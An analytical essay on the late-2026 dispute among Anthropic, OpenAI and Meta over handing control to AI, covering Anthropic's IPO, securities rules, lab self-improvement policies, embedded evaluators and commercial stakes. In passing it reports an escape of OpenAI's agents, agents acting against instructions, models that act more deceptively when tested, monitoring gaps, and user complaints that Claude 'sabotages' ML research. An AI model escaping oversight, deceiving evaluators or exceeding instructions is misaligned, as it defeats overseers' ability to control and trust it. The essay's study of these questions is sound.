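Altman also had reasons to worry that were unrelated to Anthropic's finances. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called the July escape of OpenAI's agents the company's biggest wake-up call. An unreleased OpenAI system had also just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question in mathematics, sooner than he expected.

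Until November, Altman had mostly described losing control as a danger. In a podcast that TechRadar covered on 5 November, he was still warning only that people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control and never get it back. At DealBook, he turned this warning into a criticism of other people in Silicon Valley, who he said predict or want a handover.

A campaign would explain that change, but so would the spread of the argument about handoverism in the weeks since Ball's lecture. Altman told the audience that he and Brockman had been talking about the subject a lot lately, which is unsurprising because one of their colleagues had helped start the argument.

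### Whether Altman meant Anthropic

Even if Altman had held this view for years, he could still have aimed it at Amodei, and several observers thought he did. SiliconANGLE called his August remarks "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to Amodei. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* repeated that reading, but it used the same quotations and many of the same details, so it adds little independent support. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news on X, wrote that some of Altman's recent remarks were obviously "thinly veiled jabs at Dario about this".

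In August, though, Altman had criticized people for a different fault. He was talking about those so frightened of AI escaping control that they would trade "a lot of liberty for safety", which he feared would leave a few companies in charge. In November he criticized people who would leave AI in charge. If Amodei was the target both times, Altman accused him first of guarding AI too closely and then of being too willing to let it rule. Someone could believe both, and Altman had named both dangers at the UN. But the change is also what one would expect if he was criticizing the same rival on new grounds.

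In early October, Altman told Politico that a gap remained between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, described him as pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development. The harms Altman was willing to accept were things like scams and hacks, not catastrophe, so his position doesn't contradict what he told the UN. Since he discussed Anthropic openly in October, his failure to name it when he rejected a handover is mild evidence that he had more than one company in mind.

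The statements could also have been aimed at Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with OpenAI. Mills reported that Musk had recently repeated his view that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors". That remark predicts a handover of control to AI more plainly than any of the four remarks by Amodei in the same article. Altman also used the plural at DealBook, where he worried about what "other companies" might try.

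Mills wrote that the critics' remarks "take direct aim" at what "some have come to see as" Amodei's worldview, but acknowledged that no critic had named Anthropic. Mills's claim is about which view the critics were attacking, and it relies on unnamed people to link that view to Amodei.

Mowshowitz thinks that "top AI executives" in the article is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. If he is right, this is the best evidence that Anthropic was the target, because briefing a reporter against a company is deliberate. He gives no source, but the article contains some evidence for his view. Two of the three critics it quotes rejecting a handover, Altman and Ball, work at OpenAI, and Ball spoke to Mills directly. But Ball told Mills that the view was common in AI safety circles, not that it was common at Anthropic, and answering a reporter's questions is different from planting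 a story.

Altman probably had Anthropic in mind, though perhaps not only Anthropic. Many people who follow the industry understood his statement that way, and the two companies had been arguing in public for months.

### Altman's answer about Anthropic's safety

Altman spoke about Anthropic at DealBook because the interviewer asked him directly about its safety practices. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he answered. He added that it was bad to race in "the fog of war" and that the moment called for more caution. The title of Katz's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026) includes only the "I don't know" part of his answer.

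Altman didn't bring up the subject, and his whole answer treats OpenAI and Anthropic alike. Each keeps much of its work secret, so neither can vouch for the other. Coming the day before trading began, the first half of his answer does sound like a warning to investors, but if he had wanted to frighten them, he could have named a particular failing at Anthropic or said that its models were dangerous.

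His answer reveals little about what he wanted, because almost any answer short of praise would have produced an awkward headline for Anthropic that morning. He could have declined to answer, but many people would have taken a refusal to say whether a rival was safe as a no. He did decline a different question in the same interview, according to Constantin's *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (2026), when he would not say whether Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, should return.

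### Whether the IPO decided the date

The New York Times sets the date of DealBook, and Anthropic chose when to sell its shares, so Altman could choose only whether to appear and what to say. OpenAI did choose when to publish Ball's essay. It published 27 days after the lecture, on the day DealBook took place and Anthropic set its price. That is the most suspicious date in the sequence, but companies often publish material to go with a chief executive's public appearance, so the conference explains the date at least as well as the IPO does.

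Coincidences were also common that month, because almost anything an AI executive said in the second half of November came within days of big news about a competitor. On the first morning of trading, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models and that Nvidia was looking for a chief executive. A week later, in *AI #196* (2026), he reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Huang's reinstatement.

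OpenAI does prepare its messages, however. At a summit of technology ministers in early September, Altman called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists" and rejected both "blind optimism" and "doomerism". Axios (2026) predicted that readers would hear the new phrase again. Three weeks later, Altman presented the same idea of a middle road to the UN. This message positions OpenAI between two kinds of rival, and Altman was using it more than seven weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

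The remark about handover fits that longer effort better than it fits a plan built around the IPO. In August, Altman had said that people should "deeply control the future", and he used almost the same words at DealBook. He would very likely have said the same thing there even if Anthropic had gone public in the spring.

### What Anthropic could say during the sale

American law limited what Anthropic could say. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer shares to the public before it files a prospectus. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. From filing until the sale takes effect, a company may talk to investors, but any written or broadcast offer must be the prospectus itself or meet strict conditions, which often include filing the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

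The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in a company, even if it doesn't mention the company's shares. The SEC can delay a sale over such publicity, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before Google's IPO, and Google added the whole interview to its prospectus.

Anthropic could still announce new models, because a company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives its customers. It had slightly more freedom to use other written material once it had set a price range, which Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* dates to 10 November. Nothing specifically prohibited Amodei from saying that people should govern themselves, but a cautious lawyer would ask a chief executive to postpone a long public post about the company's vision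 of the future if it was planned for the middle of the roadshow.

These limits apply to the company, its banks and others who take part in the sale, so they did not cover OpenAI and Meta, which were not selling Anthropic's shares. The two companies still had to obey the general laws against fraud, market manipulation and defamation, but an opinion about who should run society breaks none of those. OpenAI had also put off its own IPO, as Huo reported in September, which left Altman further from facing similar limits. The rivals could therefore speak more freely than Anthropic, and Altman spoke at DealBook when Amodei would have found it especially awkward to answer.

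It is less clear that anyone took advantage of this. Anthropic had most reason to be careful between 26 October and 18 November. Ball lectured before that period and Wang posted after it. Altman spoke about human control at least twice during it, but he had already been doing so for a long time. The limits loosen after the sale takes effect, but many companies stay cautious for another 25 days, while dealers generally still have to make the prospectus available to buyers. That period would have lasted until about 13 December, but Amodei answered Axios on 25 November.

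Anthropic had also warned investors in its October filing that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. That warning was more than three weeks old by the time of DealBook, so rivals would have been too late to surprise the market with a dispute about Anthropic's beliefs.

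### Wang's case

The evidence against Wang is much weaker, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to explain why he wrote that weekend.

Anthropic released the proof the day after its first day of trading, so anyone who responded quickly to the proof would also appear to be responding to the IPO. An investor who believed Wang's account of the proof might worry about new regulation, but would also conclude that Anthropic was ahead of everyone else, including Meta. This makes it less likely that Wang was trying to hurt a newly listed competitor.

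The word "handover" may have been new for Wang, but many people in the industry were using it by 22 November, and he had warned about losing control of self-improving AI in 2025. He aimed his complaint about "lazy thinking" at the AI industry. Anthropic is a natural example of a company that expects superintelligence and concentrates on making it safe, but OpenAI fits the description too. Wang may have been glad to annoy Anthropic, but there is no good evidence that he wrote the essay to do so, and the order of events makes it unlikely that he timed it to the IPO.

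### How a sincere statement can also be useful

A competitor can sincerely believe its criticism of Anthropic and still gain from voicing it around the IPO. To find out whether the IPO influenced the statement, one would have to know whether the competitor would have made it anyway. Altman's earlier speeches can't prove that he means what he says, but they show that he was expressing the same view before Anthropic had shares on sale to the public.

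Commercial interest can also influence which of its beliefs a company publicizes. Altman apparently believes both that people should keep control of the future and that the world should accept some harm from AI. OpenAI has an obvious reason to put the first belief on its website more often than the second. Amodei's charge of positioning requires only this kind of selective publicity, so it could be fair even if Altman and Wang believed what they said.

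The same is true of Amodei. About a month before Anthropic published its prospectus, he told the Security Council that the company believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing AI's dangers. He probably believes it, and a company about to sell shares would also like investors to hear it.

Internal documents could settle more than public statements can. For OpenAI, the most useful would be Altman's preparation notes for DealBook, the record of when 18 November was chosen for Ball's essay, and any messages between OpenAI's press staff and Axios before the article appeared. If OpenAI set the essay's date before it could have known when Anthropic would price its shares, the IPO could not have been the reason for that date. A memo that suggested raising the subject while Anthropic's lawyers were keeping Amodei quiet would be close to proof that OpenAI did time its statements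 to the IPO.

In Wang's case, the most useful evidence would be the date of the first draft, because a draft written before 20 November could not have begun as a response to the proof's public release. Companies seldom publish such records voluntarily, but lawsuits sometimes make them public, as happened with Anthropic's "god in a box" slide.

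## Do the companies act differently on human control?

In his post of 25 November, Amodei accused some AI chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mills reported Amodei's complaint that they repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products" or facing the hard questions behind the slogans. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's coverage, gives more of his reasoning: he wrote that every company is releasing models that complete more and more tasks by themselves, and that every company claims to understand the risks and to have safeguards.

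"Every company" includes Anthropic. Amodei can comfortably admit this because he opposes government by AI, not the automation of tasks, but Altman can say the same. A company can consistently sell an agent that writes whole programs and oppose letting one write the tax code, so similar products don't prove that the slogans are empty. How each company uses AI in its own laboratories is a better test, because AI already helps to build better AI there and the company alone decides how much of the work to give it.

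Constantin reported the next day that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had sided with Amodei against the slogans. Suleyman had criticized Anthropic in September, arguing that its way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). His agreement counts for a little more because of that criticism, but Microsoft builds its own models and had just bought Anthropic shares in the private sale alongside the IPO.

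OpenAI's closest thing to a reply is the 30 November proposal, in which Altman and Brockman cited the September pause. Meta's closest is Wang's answer to critics of his essay, in which he pointed to Meta's safety processes and the delayed Muse model.

### Four points of comparison

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of agent products | Agents that carry out long tasks unaided | The same, with some AI research skills limited in Claude Fable 5.2 | A promised "personal superintelligence" for every user |
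| AI's part in the company's own work | A goal: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | A measurement: over 90% of code contributions in September, 26% of AI research and development led by Claude in August | A forecast: AI would write most of the code for Meta's models by about October 2026 |
| Rules on recursive self-improvement | A halt at the "critical" level until safeguards exist | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on its successors | A proposal that all labs use most of their computing power to serve customers |
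| Outside oversight | Several groups have worked inside, and two of them say their access was too narrow | Embedded evaluators, and a METR review of internal data | Wang cited Meta's own processes |

### What customers can buy

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that work for long stretches without a person approving each step. Both have reported agents acting against instructions, and Fortune (2026) found their accounts very similar. Castro says employees at both companies have also asked whether some unreleased models could ever be released safely, and thinks the chief executives may be less divided in practice than in rhetoric.

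A customer's complaint revealed one real difference in a product. On 24 November a developer, Pietro Schirano, wrote on X that Claude models try to "sabotage" machine-learning research at every stage. An Anthropic spokesperson replied the next day, the day of Amodei's post. According to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), the spokesperson said that Anthropic does not degrade replies about AI research while customers are using the model, but that it had held back some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, including work on kernels.

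Kernels are small programs that make a chip do a model's arithmetic quickly. Better kernels let a lab train a larger model on the same chips, so skill at writing them contributes directly to AI self-improvement. Claude had been improving quickly at related work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that Claude, when asked to speed up the code for training a small model, made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

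Anthropic therefore made a product worse at something customers wanted, presumably for safety, which is what Amodei accused his rivals of not doing. It released that product, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, before he made the accusation. The limit probably has little effect. Schirano now sends that kind of work to other models, including OpenAI's Astra, so the limit slows him down only if those models are worse at it. It would matter even less if Anthropic's own researchers kept a version of Claude without the limit.

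Meta is harder to classify. Zuckerberg wants to give everyone an assistant that pursues its owner's goals. An assistant that books a holiday has to make dozens of choices without asking, because one that asked about each would be of little use. Meta uses "agency" to mean that the owner sets the goal, and the software may still do just as much by itself.

### How much of the labs' work AI already does

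Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, 凤凰网 noted, and the figure for September was over 90%. These figures mostly measure who writes the code. They don't show how closely people supervise it, because the percentage would be the same whether engineers checked every change or approved them all without checking.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the share kept growing by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude would lead about half by February 2027. The share could also level off, since Anthropic probably started with the projects that were easiest to delegate.

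Some outside evidence suggests that the help is real. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI assistance explained much of the gain, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

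The nearest equivalents for OpenAI and Meta are a target and a forecast, respectively. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI models within 12 to 18 months, or by October 2026 at the latest. Neither statement shows how much AI does at these companies now, so we can't use them to rank the three companies. But both companies were aiming at the kind of automation that Anthropic has measured, and Altman's second goal goes well beyond 26%.

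Anthropic's openness also makes it easier to criticize. Critics can cite the percentages it publishes, while a lab that automated just as much but published less would look more careful.

These figures don't show whether people are still supervising in any useful sense. A lab could truthfully report that people supervise all of its AI-led research even if they only read one model's summaries of another model's work. 凤凰网 relays TechCrunch's view that useful supervision is now the central difficulty, because AI is developing faster than engineers and safety specialists can fully audit it. They increasingly rely on other AI systems as judges, and judging is even harder when models detect that they are being tested and behave more deceptively.

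### Rules on self-improvement

Anthropic once promised more than it does now. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the main justification for the change, which is that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so one company that slows down may fall behind without making anyone safer. The argument is reasonable, but every other frontier developer can use it too.

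Nine months later Anthropic did slow down by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was the largest of the steps he listed that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law, and he said that no particular incident had prompted it. He also proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

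*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported further steps described in the same essay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model pending further testing. Smaller-scale research was continuing, and Amodei expected it to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

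If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, by delaying six weeks the company gives up about as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks at last year's pace, minus whatever the smaller research recovers. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors is much more modest. Parekh, citing Reuters, pointed out that Amodei, Anthropic's own chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He could answer that a law would also bind his competitors, so a longer wait would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage. That is a fair answer, but OpenAI could make the same argument, since it says it will accept limits if other labs do.

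The April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, treats AI self-improvement as one of three main categories of risk. A model reaches the "critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

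This is a definite threshold, and OpenAI has shown that it takes the framework seriously. It slowed down in August partly because of early signs that Astra might be critical in a different category, hacking. But the threshold comes late. A lab working four times as fast as in 2024 would not meet the speed test, and people could easily have lost track of the research by then.

Meta's first such policy, from February 2025, set thresholds for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not for self-improvement. Meta published it before Wang joined, so it is weak evidence of what he would do now. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among twelve companies with published policies, and automated AI research among the dangers for which developers set thresholds.

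Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power deals with self-improvement more directly, but it doesn't bind Meta yet. He was also less keen on slowing down than his peers. When the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft echoed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* noted "subtle disagreement" from him.

Amodei accused his rivals of not doing anything different "in their products" five days before he announced Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had already abandoned a training run in September, so the accusation was unfair to OpenAI if he meant its conduct as a whole. It was fairer if he meant only its products, as he said, because abandoning the run didn't change ChatGPT.

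### Who is allowed to look inside

In September the frontier companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

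OpenAI's arrangement is easier to judge because the evaluators have described it. On 16 November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI. They would look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or their successors' alignment, and for the conditions that encourage such attempts. They would also examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind the attempts.

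By 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had drawn the assignment too narrowly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that it covered "one part of one model's training", as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An evaluator with such limited access can find problems in that part of the training but can't rule them out elsewhere. Another evaluator, Transluce, also said that its pilot inside OpenAI fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised on 12 September.

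By OpenAI's account, Apollo gets models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power, which is much more than outsiders usually see. OpenAI may remove confidential material from the final report, but it also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is why the complaint is public. Granting that right suggests OpenAI wanted more than good publicity.

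METR also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and reported gaps in October. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the test, but the gaps are evidence against any claim that it already has its own agents under control.

Wang referred to "rigorous processes" inside Meta. They may well be rigorous, but outsiders can't check them, so Amodei's charge fits Meta better than OpenAI.

### Whether any lab has a plan

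Everything the labs have done so far either slows them down or lets outsiders watch them. Several critics think these measures don't address the main question of how people would stay in charge once superintelligence exists.

Apollo Research looks first for the danger inside the companies. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* uses "AI handoff" to mean the process by which people give significant decision-making power to AI systems. *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*, which it published the following month, treats the automation of a company's own AI research as a leading route to losing control. On this view, a handover could begin when a research team lets its agents choose the next experiment, without any decision by a parliament.

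*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of handoff, both worth looking for at these companies. In a trust handoff, AI systems have become capable enough, and people have given them enough power, that they could plausibly take over if they tried. In a decision handoff, AI systems are already steering society, even if people could still object but never do. A lab could go through a small version of both. It would be trusting its agents if it let them edit the training code and the monitoring software. If its researchers then approved every plan the agents proposed, the agents would also be making the lab's decisions, even with no change to the organisation chart.

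The best reply to Apollo is that a company can delegate work without giving up authority over it. People still lead about three-quarters of Anthropic's AI research, by its own figures, and the company can take back the rest. Apollo also wants companies to report to government how much of their development they have automated, and publishing these figures comes close to that. But Anthropic chose the measure and could stop publishing it. And a company can take work back only while it still employs people who know how to do it.

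Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has proposed using AI to monitor AI. His scheme needs a cap on progress, which he doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz reports that Barak expects the current path to fail, which is awkward for OpenAI.

In Barak's defence, an imperfect cap can still be useful, and there are now some candidates. OpenAI has proposed thresholds based on perplexity, and Amodei's waiting period would work as a crude speed limit. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, even if training took no time. A 14-day wait would allow about 26. Neither wait limits the size of each step, so a lab could respond by taking fewer, larger ones. Someone would have to combine the thresholds with the waiting period, and then get every lab to accept both.

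The remark by roon, the OpenAI employee, that organisations succeed by betting on AI is a serious objection to any company that promises to hold back alone. But success also depends on the rules. An airline would save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but none does, because regulators require two. No airline loses business by complying, since its competitors must follow the same rule. The remark describes how organisations fared when almost nobody restricted their use of AI. To change that, governments would need rules that also reach foreign labs, which would be far harder to enforce than the two-pilot rule.

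Mowshowitz draws the bleakest conclusion, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative to handing control to AI that he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last.

If every country agreed to use superintelligence only as an adviser, with a human official approving each decision, the agreement would be unstable because the country whose officials approved fastest would get the most out of the superintelligence. The fastest official is one who never says no, so the agreement could stop working without anyone breaking it.

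Amodei says careful work can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that even Anthropic's best practice remains "woefully inadequate". Häggström compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the second. He thinks the driver has to stop.

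The comparison assumes that there is a cliff and that nobody can find it by going slowly. Amodei disputes both assumptions. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The problem of other countries is also the best reply to Mowshowitz. Like the plans he rejects, an agreement not to build superintelligence looks unstable because whoever cheats could gain an enormous advantage. He could answer that a ban on building would be easier to check than a rule about use, at least while training takes so many chips. Inspectors can look for huge data centres, but they cannot easily tell whether an official is really thinking before approving an AI's advice.

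In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project comes closer to a plan. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. His plan and Mowshowitz's ban both depend on governments that have not agreed to them. Anthropic can carry out its 14-day wait by itself, but nobody expects that to solve the problem.

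*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on LessWrong, offers a more hopeful reply. It suggests that AI systems might return decisions to people after a handover, and that this is likely enough to justify keeping human decision-making institutions running in the meantime. Whether the systems would give power back depends on whether they are aligned, which people may be unable to check. The advice about institutions is sound in any case, because people who had closed their parliaments and stopped training officials could not govern themselves even if AI systems returned power to them.

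## What the three companies had at stake commercially

Amodei accused his rivals of commercial positioning, implying that OpenAI and Meta would gain if customers, investors or recruits came to see Anthropic as the lab that would surrender control. Neither company has said it would gain from this. Altman and Brockman wrote that their September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but neither they nor Wang named a commercial interest in the argument over handover. Anthropic told investors that its stance on AI safety could hurt its business. Any other claim about who stood to gain is an inference, either by reporters and analysts or from the companies' finances.

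### Anthropic's customers and staff

In its prospectus, Anthropic described the harm as a political and regulatory backlash against its stance on safety. Companies usually attract such a backlash by asking for too many restrictions on AI, whereas critics of handover say Anthropic would give AI too much power. Parekh noticed that the filing did not include what outcome the founders wanted for humanity, so it gave investors worried about a handover little information.

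Competition is a more awkward risk for Anthropic. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company expects that without recursive self-improvement it will lose to its rivals. So each limit it accepts on AI that builds AI may reassure the public but also weakens its business plan.

That plan depends on very fast growth. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Anthropic's annualized revenue (its recent sales projected over a full year) passed $65 billion by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In the 11 months to August, the company agreed to buy $517 billion of computing capacity. That is nearly eight years of revenue at July's rate, and Anthropic would presumably still owe much of it if customers left.

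Most of those customers are businesses, and they want an agent that does what they ask and leaves everything else alone. A hospital group choosing a billing system would ask whether the agent had ever changed a record without permission, but probably not what a co-founder expects society to look like in 2050. The handover charge would cost Anthropic sales if buyers suspected that a company willing to let AI govern had built a product that exceeds its instructions.

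There is little sign of that so far. Schirano, the developer who moved his machine-learning research to other models, complained that Claude did too little. His is only one case, but it shows that a company can also lose customers through caution.

AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, after Amodei called for slower development. But Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would necessarily hold such calls against the companies, because none was offering to cancel its IPO or stop training models. If Luria is right, investors mostly ignore what AI executives say about the future until it changes their companies' spending.

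Recruits may care more, since Anthropic has long attracted researchers who worry about AI. Some of them have begun to leave the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

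A reputation for wanting a handover could attract people like these or put them off. If Teslo's estimate is roughly right, a large minority of the AI safety community already holds some version of the view, so it would put off a smaller share of them than of the public. A researcher who left for Coxon's reasons would have no cause to go to OpenAI instead.

The share price also matters to recruitment, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. A fall after the sale took no cash from the company, which had already received the proceeds. But staff held about 1.03 billion unvested share units, which lost nearly $16 billion in value when the price fell from $97.17 at the first close to $81.91 on 24 November. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day.

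The founders had money at stake too. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the IPO (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*) and kept far more. At about $83 a share, investors were paying roughly 40 times Anthropic's sales over the previous twelve months. They were paying for growth, so any story that made growth look less likely could lower the price a lot.

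### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't force the company to change course. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so when the founders agree, they can outvote all other shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and can remove four of the seven directors, and the founders control the shareholder vote that elects the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

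Anthropic's trust picks most of the company's board, which strongly protects management from one kind of market pressure. At most listed companies, an investor who thinks management has given up profit for principle can buy a stake, campaign for new directors and sometimes win. At Anthropic that campaign would fail. If Amodei postponed a lucrative model by six months, no group of funds could vote him out, because only the board could remove him.

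The trust's independence is harder to judge. It is meant to have five trustees, and the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found nothing in the prospectus that clearly gives the board final authority over whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

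Legal authority may not be enough for a board to prevail if employees can leave and investors can take their money elsewhere. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

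Anthropic's structure has the same gap. It protects the founders from shareholders who want more profit, but not from customers who cancel, engineers who leave because their shares have halved, or suppliers waiting for their part of $517 billion.

Because shareholders cannot replace Anthropic's management, the founders' own beliefs matter more commercially than they would elsewhere. An investor who fears a handover has to trust seven people, so Gurley had a fair reason to ask founders to disclose where they stand.

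### OpenAI's postponed IPO

OpenAI competes with Anthropic most directly, since both sell agents to businesses, so it had the most to gain if those businesses lost confidence in Claude. It would also have liked to raise money through an IPO, as Anthropic did. In June both companies filed confidentially to go public, in the same fortnight that they published warnings about the speed of AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Only Anthropic went ahead. In an interview that Fortune published on 12 September, Altman called an IPO at that point "ill-advised", which put OpenAI's off until 2027 at the earliest.

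In late November, Anthropic had just raised $119.5 billion, while OpenAI still had to pay for its chips from sales and whatever private investors and lenders would provide. OpenAI therefore had a good commercial reason to remind everyone that it had promised to keep people in charge of AI.

Outsiders can't precisely compare OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's, because Anthropic now has to publish its accounts and OpenAI, as a private company, doesn't. Claims about their shares of the business market are even less reliable, because many firms pay for both and the shares depend on whether one counts customers, spending or use.

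But OpenAI also had something to lose if Anthropic's debut went badly. When OpenAI goes public, investors will look at Anthropic's shares to decide what a frontier lab is worth. A lab with $30 billion in annual sales would be worth $1.2 trillion at Anthropic's multiple of 40 times sales, but $600 billion if the market marked Anthropic down to 20 times. OpenAI would gain from taking Anthropic's customers but lose if investors lost confidence in AI companies in general.

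OpenAI would profit most from criticism that hurt only Anthropic. Altman's remarks at DealBook were poorly suited to this, because he complained about Silicon Valley as a whole, and anyone alarmed by talk of losing control of the future could easily be alarmed by OpenAI too. The essay OpenAI published the same day had the same drawback, because Ball attributed the silent consensus to the whole industry.

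Investors who wanted OpenAI to drop its promises would find it almost as hard to overrule as Anthropic. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

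### Meta

Meta had the least to gain if Anthropic lost customers, because a bank that stopped using Claude to write software would not spend the money on Instagram advertising instead. But Meta still needed its own AI to succeed. Lichtenberg noted that the company had raised the low end of its planned 2026 capital spending in every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. Meta had also paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, in the deal that brought in Wang.

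Wang's own account did not flatter Meta's position. In his essay he celebrated a competitor's proof, and in his reply to critics he cited the months-long delay to Muse. Meta can present the delay as evidence of care, but it also gave Claude and OpenAI's models more time without a new rival, so citing it was an odd choice if the aim was to win business from them.

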